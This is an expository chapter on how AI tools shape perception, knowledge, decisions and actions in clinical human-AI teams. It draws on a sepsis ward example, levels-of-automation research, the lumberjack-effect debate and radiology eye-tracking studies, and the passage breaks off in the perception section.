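# How AI Affects Perception, Knowledge, Decision and Action in Human-AI Teams

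## The joint decision and the terms used to describe it

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that jointly produce a decision. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with a detection program and a ward doctor who uses a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Research on these teams grew largely out of older work on automation, much of it in aviation and the military. This research examines how the AI's contribution changes what people notice, believe, choose and do.

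Researchers disagree about the word "team". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report that deals mainly with military systems, describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's objection that calling a machine a "teammate" raises expectations it cannot meet and blurs who is in control. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances". The committee kept the word because people and AI systems can depend on each other's work in a common task, and it added that teammates need not be equal in responsibility or authority. The usual reason for building such teams, according to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical papers, is to get results that neither people nor machines reach alone, but teams often fall short of that aim.

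### One patient on a ward

Suppose a 74-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a hip replacement. Overnight her heart rate rises, her blood pressure slowly falls and her temperature reaches 38.1°C. A program that scans every patient's record computes her risk of sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Her score crosses a threshold, and an alert appears on the nurse's and doctor's screens. Hospitals have had such tools for years. The University of Kansas Health System has used a model to catch emergencies early for more than a decade, according to *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026), a report by the local radio station KCUR. The alert points to one patient and one danger. The nurse still has to go to the bedside, check that the readings are real and look for what the record does not contain, such as new confusion or a soaked dressing.

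The doctor then opens an AI-written summary of the record. It mentions the operation, a urinary catheter, cloudy urine and a rising white cell count, all of which fit an infection. Summaries like this are now routine. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, says more than 300 healthcare organisations use them, according to *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that had 1,028 users in five months. In the pilot there, summarising, finding information and drafting notes accounted for over 70% of use.

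The doctor still has to judge whether the summary is true and whether it is complete, and completeness is much harder to judge. Suppose this summary omits a drop in the woman's haemoglobin since yesterday and a scanned letter from another hospital that records a severe penicillin allergy. The University of Pennsylvania's record assistant, *Chart Hero*, links its answers to the underlying documents so that a doctor can check a statement against its source, but no link leads to a fact that the summary left out. In Epic's own survey, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on outside records had shown them something they would otherwise have missed, but users cannot report what a summary failed to show them.

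The AI system then recommends taking blood cultures, giving fluids and starting a broad-spectrum antibiotic from the penicillin family. The doctor has to ask whether the treatment suits this patient and whether sepsis is the right diagnosis, since bleeding around the new hip would also raise her heart rate and lower her blood pressure.

Last, the AI prepares the order by filling in the drug, dose, route and time, and queues it for signature. The doctor checks and signs it, then the nurse checks it again and gives the drug. Somebody has to watch the patient over the next hour and stop the infusion if she reacts badly.

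### Four stages, seldom in a straight line

Each step on the ward belongs mainly to one of four stages:

- **Perception:** gathering, filtering and highlighting the signals that people attend to. The automation literature calls this "information acquisition".
- **Knowledge:** turning signals into beliefs about what is happening and what will follow, or "information analysis".
- **Decision:** generating options, comparing them and choosing one.
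- **Action:** carrying out the chosen option, monitoring it, and stopping or correcting it.

Automation researchers have built a formal scheme of stages and levels on this division, but real decisions do not always go through the stages in order. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how clinicians diagnose sepsis by forming hypotheses, ordering tests, revising the hypotheses when results arrive, and then deciding. A blood culture takes at least eight hours, which may be too long to wait, so doctors often have to act on a belief they expect to revise. If the woman's blood pressure keeps falling after fluids and antibiotics, that is new evidence, and the team has to reconsider whether she is bleeding. People also skip stages, as when a nurse who finds a patient unresponsive calls the emergency team first and leaves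 the diagnosis for later.

A single AI output can also belong to more than one stage. A hospital manager may think of a sepsis alert as an aid to noticing. Zhang and colleagues place Epic's widely used sepsis module at the final step of the clinical process, because a score above the threshold amounts to a suggested diagnosis that the clinician can accept, reject or dismiss. The five physicians and one nurse they interviewed had all used the module and regarded it as useless or even as a competitor. In response, the researchers built a prototype that shows how uncertain the prediction is and lists the missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. Six people recruited through personal contacts cannot represent clinicians in general, but their complaint is informative about timing. They needed help while they were working out what was wrong, but the module gave them a suggested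 diagnosis.

### Situation awareness

The psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley introduced the standard account of what a person knows during such a task. She defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. On the ward, the nurse reaches the first level when she registers a heart rate of 118 and new confusion. She reaches the second when she interprets them together as signs of failing circulation instead of pain after surgery, and the third when she expects the woman to need intensive care before morning unless someone treats her.

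The first level of situation awareness corresponds to the perception stage and the other two to the knowledge stage. But the stages describe work that a person or a machine can do, while situation awareness, as the term applies to the ward staff, is what a person understands once that work is done. An AI system can accurately project a patient's decline and give the doctor a number without the doctor understanding why it is high. Situation awareness matters for performance. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where it predicted how well people did.

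Each member of a team also needs the awareness that their own job demands. If the patient's daughter has told the nurse about the penicillin allergy but the doctor who signs the order has not heard of it, the nurse's knowledge does not protect the patient. The doctor also needs some awareness of the AI system itself, including whether it had access to scanned letters and whether it had last night's blood results when it wrote the summary.

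### Relying on AI too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A doctor who has seen the falling haemoglobin but treats only for sepsis because the AI recommended it makes a commission error. An omission error occurs when another patient is getting worse but nobody looks at him for three hours because his score stays under the threshold.

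An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives an idea of how strongly suggested ratings can influence radiologists' judgments. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The suggestions were only presented as coming from a new AI product, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe is algorithmic, and its percentages do not apply to a deployed tool.

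Overreliance is narrower than automation bias. It means accepting wrong AI output when the person could have done better without it. Suppose a doctor who always asks about allergies before prescribing skips the question because the AI's order arrived complete, and she prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient. She has overrelied on the AI, but a colleague who never asks has not, because he would have made the same mistake unaided. Automation bias is a habit that does no visible harm while the AI is right, whereas overreliance is a failure on a particular case. To establish overreliance, researchers need to know how people perform without the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals with such a baseline, in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. The review reports that correct advice raised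 the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, presumably meaning the odds, since a probability above one in ten cannot rise tenfold.

Underreliance is the opposite failure: rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right when the person's own answer is wrong. The woman does have sepsis, the alert is correct, and the doctor, on her tenth alert of the night, puts the fast pulse down to pain and dismisses it. The clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed may have done this at times, but a low opinion of a tool is not underreliance in itself. It becomes underreliance only on the occasions when the tool was right and they were not. (How researchers turn these definitions into measures is a matter for the study of the decision stage.)

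Complementarity means that the team performs better than either the human or the AI alone. Suppose the ward's doctors would judge 80 of 100 alerts correctly without help, and the AI alone would judge 85 correctly. The team is complementary if it gets 90 right. If it gets 83 right, the AI has helped the doctors, but the hospital would have got more right answers by using the AI alone.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, that had a worse result than that second case. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and some with conventional resources only. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. Underreliance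 could explain this result, but so could physicians not asking the questions that would have elicited the model's better answers, and the scores don't show which explanation is right. A later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks, cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did find a modest improvement when physicians received information in sequence.

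The National Academies committee expects no advantage from human-AI teaming unless people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input and control it in time. Making the model more accurate does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

### What the final decision leaves out

A correct decision is weak evidence that the team reasoned well. In the mammogram experiment, a reader who copied the first ten suggestions without looking at the images would have been right every time. Only the wrong suggestions distinguished readers who checked from those who copied. Similarly, suppose the woman on the ward has a urinary infection, no allergy and no bleed, and she recovers on the antibiotic. One doctor might have examined her, considered bleeding and ruled it out; another might have signed because the order was there. The record would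 contain the same order and recovery in both cases, but whether the doctor checked will matter to the next patient for whom the AI is wrong. A wrong decision is also weak evidence that the team reasoned badly, since a careful team that has to treat before the culture result arrives will sometimes treat the wrong condition.

A signature also does not show where the decision was made. By the time the doctor compares two antibiotics, the alert has named sepsis, the summary has brought together the facts that fit it, and the recommendation has listed treatments for it. She is free to choose either drug, but nothing on the screen would prompt her to consider bleeding instead. A NATO working group, whose criteria the National Academies committee reports, requires more than freedom of choice for human control to be meaningful. The person must also be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time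 to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system will do. A tired doctor with a partial summary has freedom of choice, and her right to refuse the order gives her some influence over the system's behaviour, but she may lack the time, the understanding and the ability to predict what the system will do.

This early influence becomes more likely as AI output arrives sooner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions during simulated consultations, while physicians were still collecting information and forming hypotheses. A physician who receives suggestions this early may never form an independent first opinion to compare with the AI's.

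Evidence from real clinics, however, counts against the fear that physicians simply copy what the AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before the specialist consultation. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The trial is less informative about rare cases, because comparing whole groups of notes can easily miss a few patients whose diagnosis the chatbot changed.

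### AI that informs, recommends or acts

The last distinction is what the AI contributes, which determines the kind of checking left to the person. If the AI supplies information, such as a summary of a patient's record, the doctor has to check it for errors and gaps and draw the conclusion herself. If it makes a recommendation, she has to evaluate that recommendation, ideally against a view of her own. If it acts, for instance by changing an infusion rate, she has to notice any mistake and intervene before it does harm, and she may have little time.

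Some products do not fit clearly into one of these categories. Epic's Best Care Choices for My Patient, live at nearly 60 organisations according to Fierce Healthcare, shows how similar patients responded to various treatments. Formally that is information, but a doctor who sees that one treatment had much better results than the others will probably read it as advice. An order prepared by AI falls between a recommendation and an action, because it doesn't reach the patient until someone signs it, but the AI's choice of dose and timing stands unless the doctor changes it.

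A single language-model assistant can now summarise a patient's record, recommend treatment and prepare the order in one exchange. Epic says its AI Charting feature listens to a patient visit, drafts the clinician's note, and suggests and queues orders. The same assistant, Art, also summarises the chart. Epic has begun to offer hospitals a platform for building agents that act across workflows, with wide release planned for 2027. On the ward, the doctor could ask one question about the woman in bed 12 and receive a summary, a proposed treatment and an order ready to sign. The three would agree with one another, but this would be poor confirmation because all three could rest on the same reading of the record, with the same allergy letter missing. A hurried reader might still take the agreement as confirmation.

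## The four-stage model and the evidence for its predictions

Dividing joint decisions into perception, knowledge, decision and action follows a model from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and tools. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far to automate each. They started from the observation that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. For example, a doctor who no longer searches a patient's record herself has the new task of checking the search results.

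The 2000 model rates a system's automation on four scales, one for each function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. On the ward, these correspond to perception, knowledge, decision and action. Engineers had often placed a whole system on one scale from manual to automatic. In the 2000 model, each function can have its own level, so a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the physician, or leave diagnosis to the physician and let a program choose the treatment. The four levels together make up the system's profile.

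### Levels of automation

For the decision stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a scale of ten levels that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 on remote-controlled undersea machines. With a doctor as the user, it runs as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the doctor finds the options and chooses.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
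5. It carries out its suggestion if the doctor approves.
6. It gives the doctor a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the doctor.
8. It acts, and informs the doctor only if she asks.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the doctor hears of it.
10. It decides and acts without any reference to the doctor.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters on a busy ward because, if the doctor is with another patient, treatment starts at level 6 but not at level 5.

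The other stages have no agreed scale of this kind, although the 2000 paper gives examples of lower and higher levels. Highlighting is a fairly low level of automation for information acquisition because the raw data stay in view, as when a ward list puts the sickest patients at the top. Filtering is a higher level because the user sees only the selected items. If the ward list shows only patients above the alert threshold, a nurse who relies on it will not see a patient whose score is one point too low.

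Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose between profiles by first considering how each would affect people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. An unreliable program might be acceptable at a given level of automation if it orders repeat blood tests, but not if it orders penicillin.

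### The ward AI's profile

The system that raised the alert about the 74-year-old woman has a different level at each stage.

| Stage | What the AI does | What the staff do | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Scans every record and puts an alert on the screen | Examine the patient and notice what nobody has recorded | High for recorded data, none for the rest |
| Knowledge | Computes the sepsis risk and writes the summary | Check the summary and consider other diagnoses | High |
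| Decision | Recommends cultures, fluids and one antibiotic | Accept, change or reject the recommendation | 4 on the ten-level scale |
| Action | Fills in the order and queues it | Sign the order, give the drug, watch the patient | Low |

A profile like this helps a hospital see what a software change would do. Suppose the hospital connects the ordering system to the infusion pump, so that the doctor's signature starts the drug. The recommendation on her screen looks the same as before, but the system has moved to level 5 and now automates most of the action stage. The change removes the nurse's check before the drug is given, which might have been the only time someone who knew about the penicillin allergy saw the order.

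The alert belongs in two rows of the table because displaying it directs attention, while computing the score behind it is analysis. Someone has to decide which of these functions "the alert" refers to before assigning it a level.

### Degree of automation and the lumberjack effect

To test the model, researchers needed a way to compare how automated different systems were, so they introduced the degree of automation. Other things equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage, reaches a later stage, or both.

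This definition can rank some systems by degree of automation, but it can't measure the difference between them. A summary with a recommendation is more automated than the same summary alone, but nobody can say by how much. Some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, one program might filter a patient's record heavily and recommend nothing, while another shows the whole record and suggests an antibiotic. The first does more at an early stage and the second reaches a later one, so the definition does not determine which is more automated.

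The main prediction about degree of automation is the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also reduce situation awareness, so that performance is worse when the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a talk given at NASA, argued that automation helps but can fail, and that people may respond poorly when it does. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a navigation aid for surgeons. While the aid works, surgeons with the more automated version should be faster and more accurate. When it makes an error, their performance should suffer more than that of surgeons with a simpler version.

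The proposed explanation is partly that when a machine does more of a task, people generally turn their attention to other things, so they know less about the task when they have to take it over again. It is also that people remember and understand better what they have produced themselves, so a doctor who has chosen a treatment knows the case better than one who has only approved it.

Automation can be worth having despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose that adding recommendations to the ward's summaries gains *G* on each case where the AI is right and loses *L* on each case where it fails, and that it fails on a proportion *p* of cases. The average benefit per case is then (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. To use invented numbers, if a failure loses 30 times as much as a routine case gains, the recommendations are worth having as long as the AI fails on fewer than about 3.2% of cases. The hospital would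 gain on average at a failure rate of 2% and lose at 5%. It therefore needs to know the size of the gain and the loss as well as their direction.

### What eighteen experiments found

Most of the quantitative evidence for the effect comes from a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, asked other researchers for technical reports, and found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on a relevant measure. The tasks included air traffic control, process control and the supervision of drones, and the participants were students in all but four experiments.

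Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team could not average them. Instead, they ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by result, giving two conditions the same rank by result if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when there is no relation.

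In an experiment with three systems, the first might give a summary, the second add a recommendation, and the third also prepare an order. If routine performance improves significantly at each step, tau is +1. If it improves significantly only with the third system, the first two tie. Two of the three pairs then go in the predicted direction, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the third system saved ten seconds or ten minutes.

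The team then averaged the correlations across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
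| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

The result for routine performance is fairly solid. Only one of the 16 experiments found that more automation made routine work worse, and three found no relation. The other results are weaker. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no relation and two found an improvement. For workload, the reported p-value does not match the t statistic beside it. A t of −1.28 from 12 experiments gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the reported figure. These experiments therefore do not establish that a higher degree of automation reduces workload, though it would be reasonable to expect that it does.

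Another limitation is that the meta-analysis measures failure performance only in complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. On the ward, this would include the sepsis program going offline but not the program recommending penicillin for an allergic patient. Wrong advice of this kind is probably the greater worry with AI. The meta-analysis does include cases in which people followed wrong advice, but it counts them as signs of lost situation awareness. This makes the measure of awareness partly a measure of failure performance, so it cannot give independent evidence that people perform badly because they have lost awareness.

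Designers have probably taken most notice of the finding about the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. On the ward, this boundary would fall between the summary and the recommendation. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of it, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine takes over some or all of the choice of action. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern.

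The −0.90 is the average of two correlations, −0.82 and −1, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who were also on the meta-analysis team, had worked on both. The team looked for this boundary after seeing the overall results, as one of several factors that might explain differences between experiments. Two experiments from one research group are slender evidence for a general rule about where to stop automating. The boundary may still be right, since it is plausible that people stay aware of the situation when they make the choices themselves.

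The meta-analysis counts against the popular advice to aim for a medium degree of automation. It found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. However, its data could not show whether the drawbacks increase steadily or suddenly, because it ranked the degrees of automation and ranks don't measure how far apart they are.

### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that these results would hold for experts doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Calhoun and colleagues tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and routine performance got worse with more automation. Cummings and Mitchell gave active-duty personnel a futuristic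 task and found no effect on routine performance or situation awareness. Metzger and Parasuraman found no effect on any measure among air traffic controllers. Only Sarter and Schroeder, who tested airline pilots in a full simulator, found the expected improvement in routine performance.

This evidence is too limited to show that experts are immune. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition, so both studies could easily have missed a real effect. The pilot experiment also supports the lumberjack effect more than its single entry suggests. The 2014 team cited it as an example of the full trade-off, with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance when the automation failed.

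Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. A computerised system supported the procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual operation, and every crew worked at all four. During the scenarios, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, and the crews had to deal with it.

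Higher degrees of automation did not significantly change workload or the crews' handling of the fault. Situation awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The researchers concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues answered that Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The valve failed but the procedure system kept working, and it would be unsurprising for a working aid to help a crew manage a fault, or at least not get in the way. The equivalent on a hospital ward would be testing whether a working AI harms the care of a patient whose drip has come out. A test of the lumberjack effect, as they understand it, would have required the procedure system to stop working, suggest a wrong step or omit a critical fact.

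This objection is a good one if the question is whether people can recover from bad advice. But plant designers also need to know what happens when something goes wrong in a plant with more or less automation, and the objection is weaker there. The experiment gives a little evidence on that question, but eight crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that anyone who claims there is no effect should show that the experiment could have detected one. They also noted that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, so the experiment could not have shown a trade-off between routine and failure performance.

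The two sides also disagreed about whether the crews' situation awareness had really improved. After each scenario, operators judged how important various plant parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a fair point, and it fits Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which stresses the current state and what comes next. They also argued that the questions partly measured general knowledge of the plant. This is a less convincing explanation of the result, because the same crews worked in every condition and their general knowledge should not have risen and fallen with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier described the trend as a large experimental effect, and the crews do seem to have understood something better, but it may not have been the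 kind of awareness that helps when automation fails.

The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack model. As automation increased, they reported more trouble with being "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the system was doing, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered, but Wickens and colleagues considered them the data most relevant to the research question. Experienced operators may sense a danger that a few simulated faults do not reveal, or they may dislike giving up control, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

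In their counter-reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and continued to warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. They saw no logical reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Their own experiment cannot confirm that suspicion, because a non-significant difference among eight crews is compatible with both a trivial effect and one large enough to matter. A range of plausible values for the effect would have been more useful to designers than a significance test alone.

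Another nuclear study's results were closer to the lumberjack model's predictions. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared paper, electronic and fully computer-based procedures. With more automation, operators performed well and had less mental workload, but their situation awareness declined. So two experiments on automated procedures in the same industry found opposite effects on situation awareness. They used different procedures, and the effect may well depend on how researchers measure awareness and how clearly the displays show what the automation is doing.

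Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the 2014 results do not transfer automatically from students to experts, and Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear experiment does not refute the effect. But Wickens and colleagues also called it an open question whether the effect holds in real work settings, which is a much weaker claim than the one designers tend to take from the meta-analysis. They also pointed to aviation accident reports, where lost awareness often appears. We know from these reports that experienced pilots can lose track of automated systems, but we cannot tell whether a higher degree of automation makes this more likely, because there are no comparable reports on uneventful flights.

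For a hospital, then, the prediction is a reason to test what happens when the AI fails and not a reliable forecast of how badly the staff will cope. Ward staff are experts, as the nuclear operators were, but a nurse with eight patients has many more demands on her attention than a crew working through a procedure. If the lumberjack effect works by letting attention move elsewhere, a ward would be a likely place to find it. (The meta-analysis found no sign that the number of competing tasks mattered, but it had few experiments to compare.)

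### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve led to a wider dispute over what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition includes only breakdowns and errors of the automated system itself, while the broad one includes any behaviour the user did not expect.

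Aviation accidents show what the narrow definition misses. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines flight was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle reduced power for landing, as it was designed to do at that height, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Someone who examined only the throttle's software might have concluded that the automation had worked, even though it cut power when the pilots still needed it.

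Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification that separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or loss of power, from systemic failures, in which connected parts produce a bad result together. They added a category for breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, such as when a system enters a mode its users cannot see. Most experiments have not used systemic failures. When Kanaan and Donmez applied the classification to research on driving automation, they found only two studies that did.

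On the ward, the missing allergy letter is a systemic failure. The summary program may have accurately summarised every document available to it, but the scanned letter was not among them because nobody had converted it into text. On a narrow definition the AI did not fail, and a hospital that tests the program on its own, using complete records, could report excellent accuracy even though the patient would still receive the penicillin.

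The alert is harder to classify. If the woman is bleeding and does not have sepsis, the program has correctly calculated a high score from real measurements that have another cause. Hospitals expect some false alarms from any threshold, so the program is working as specified even though its output is wrong. Whether this counts as an automation failure depends on whether the program is judged against its specification or against the help the doctor needed.

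Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification that builds on a well-known division of human work into practised skills, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses on the display, since automation can work as designed and still contribute to an accident if the crew do not understand its state. The sepsis alert, for instance, could show that blood loss would produce the same score. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warned that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the system is defined more broadly. If the system includes the scanner, the records office and the hospital's staffing, nearly every bad outcome counts as a system failure, and the term no longer identifies anything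 in particular.

The definition of automation failure determines which results would count against the lumberjack effect. The prediction becomes very hard to refute if researchers can reject an experiment afterwards because the wrong component failed, and too easy to confirm if they can call any bad outcome an automation failure. Researchers can avoid both problems by stating before the experiment which component will fail, how it will fail and what the users will be able to see. Wickens and colleagues would have had a stronger case against the nuclear study if the 2014 meta-analysis had specified what had to fail. Its measure of complete breakdown covers a much narrower range of failures than their reply mentions.

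### Why a language model does not have a fixed stage

Some practitioners had given up on levels of automation before language models arrived. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had based written policies on a simple hierarchy of levels. With experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so the airlines let them choose a combination that suited the situation. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anybody there found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes.

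The car industry, by contrast, has adopted a standard set of levels for automated driving, partly by excluding automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the underlying concepts are faulty and that finer levels will not fix them. They may be right about detailed design, but the practitioners' complaints are mainly evidence that a single scale poorly describes a system with many functions. The 2000 model already allows for that by giving each function its own level.

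A general-purpose language model is also hard to classify under the 2000 model. A designer can assign a level to an infusion pump because the pump does the same kind of work every day, but a language model's stage depends largely on what the doctor asks. If she asks for the overnight results, it gathers information. If she asks what could explain them, it analyses. If she then asks what to prescribe, perhaps ten seconds later, it moves to level 3 or 4 on the decision scale. A colleague using the same product might never ask for a recommendation. A single profile of the product would not describe either doctor's situation, so each exchange needs its own profile.

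Even a single answer can be hard to assign to one stage. Suppose the doctor asks only for a summary and the model writes that the findings are "consistent with urinary sepsis; antibiotics not yet started". A doctor who reads this at three in the morning will probably take it as a recommendation, although it doesn't contain one. A language model can thus cross the boundary between analysis and action selection with four words at the end of a summary, which matters if that boundary is as important as the 2014 team believed. A hospital cannot keep the model on the safer, analysis side just by calling the product a summary tool.

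The model also assumes that the levels of automation at different stages are largely independent. That is reasonable when different companies make the monitor and the pump, but less so when one language model produces the summary, the recommendation and the order. All three can then contain the same misreading and seem to confirm one another, so automating a later stage adds this risk as well as raising the degree of automation. Control-loop models, which track what passes back and forth between people and machines, are better suited than the four-stage model to repeated exchanges with such a system.

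Finally, the lumberjack effect depends on a contrast between routine operation and failure, but a language model's answer is often partly right and partly wrong. It might identify the infection correctly and propose a sensible amount of fluid, but recommend an antibiotic that the patient cannot take. The system hasn't broken down, and the doctor never has to take over from it. Researchers would have to judge each claim in such an answer separately and record what the doctor did with it.

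None of the experiments in this dispute used a language model, and the recent medical trials mostly don't supply the missing evidence. The trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians, for example, can show whether access to the model helped, but not whether the physicians would have done better with a tool that only gave summaries. A direct test would give four groups of doctors the same patients. One group would work without AI, and the other three would use the same language model, with one receiving only summaries, another summaries and recommendations, and the third summaries, recommendations and prepared orders. Some summaries would omit an important fact, some recommendations would be wrong, and at some point the system would go offline.

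Such a test would need many more participants than the nuclear study had. People who have caught one failure tend to watch for the next, so researchers can measure each doctor's reaction to an unexpected failure only once. In the nuclear study, every crew met a fault in every condition, so by the fourth scenario the crews were very unlikely to be surprised.

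## Perception: what AI leads people to notice and miss

An AI system can affect a judgment before anyone weighs the evidence, because it influences which patients and facts get attention. On the ward, it can do this in five ways.

| What the AI does | What the nurse sees | What disappears | Can she notice the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Only the patients above the threshold | Everybody else | Only if the screen shows how many it has hidden, or she already knows one of them |
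| Ranks | Every patient, in order of risk | Nothing at first, but she may never reach the bottom of the list | She can scroll down, but a wrong order looks like a right one |
| Highlights | The whole record or image, with part of it marked | Attention to the unmarked parts | Hardly, because everything is still on the screen |
| Alerts | An interruption about one patient | Whatever she would have noticed in the meantime | She knows about the interruption but not what it cost |
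| Stays silent | An ordinary screen | The prompt that a better program would have given | Not until the patient gets worse |

These differ less in practice than in the table. If a nurse has a ranked list of 28 patients and time to check six, the list in effect filters out the other 22. Unlike with a filter, she could still look at them, but this helps only if something prompts her to.

The absence of an alert is also ambiguous. The program may have computed a low score, received no new readings since two in the morning, or stopped running. A screen that shows only alerts looks the same in all three cases. Showing the time and result of the last score would let the nurse tell them apart, although it would not reveal whether a low score was wrong.

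### Narrower search around a mark

Experts miss things even when they work without AI. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography occur because the radiologist never searched the area containing the lesion. AI could prevent many of these errors by marking that area.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues measured how AI marks affect where radiologists look. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, once unaided and once with a program that scores suspicious regions. With AI, they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area of the lesion instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Total reading time hardly changed, so they had moved attention from the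 rest of the breast to the suspicious area. They also became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, with the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect) rising from 0.93 to 0.97.

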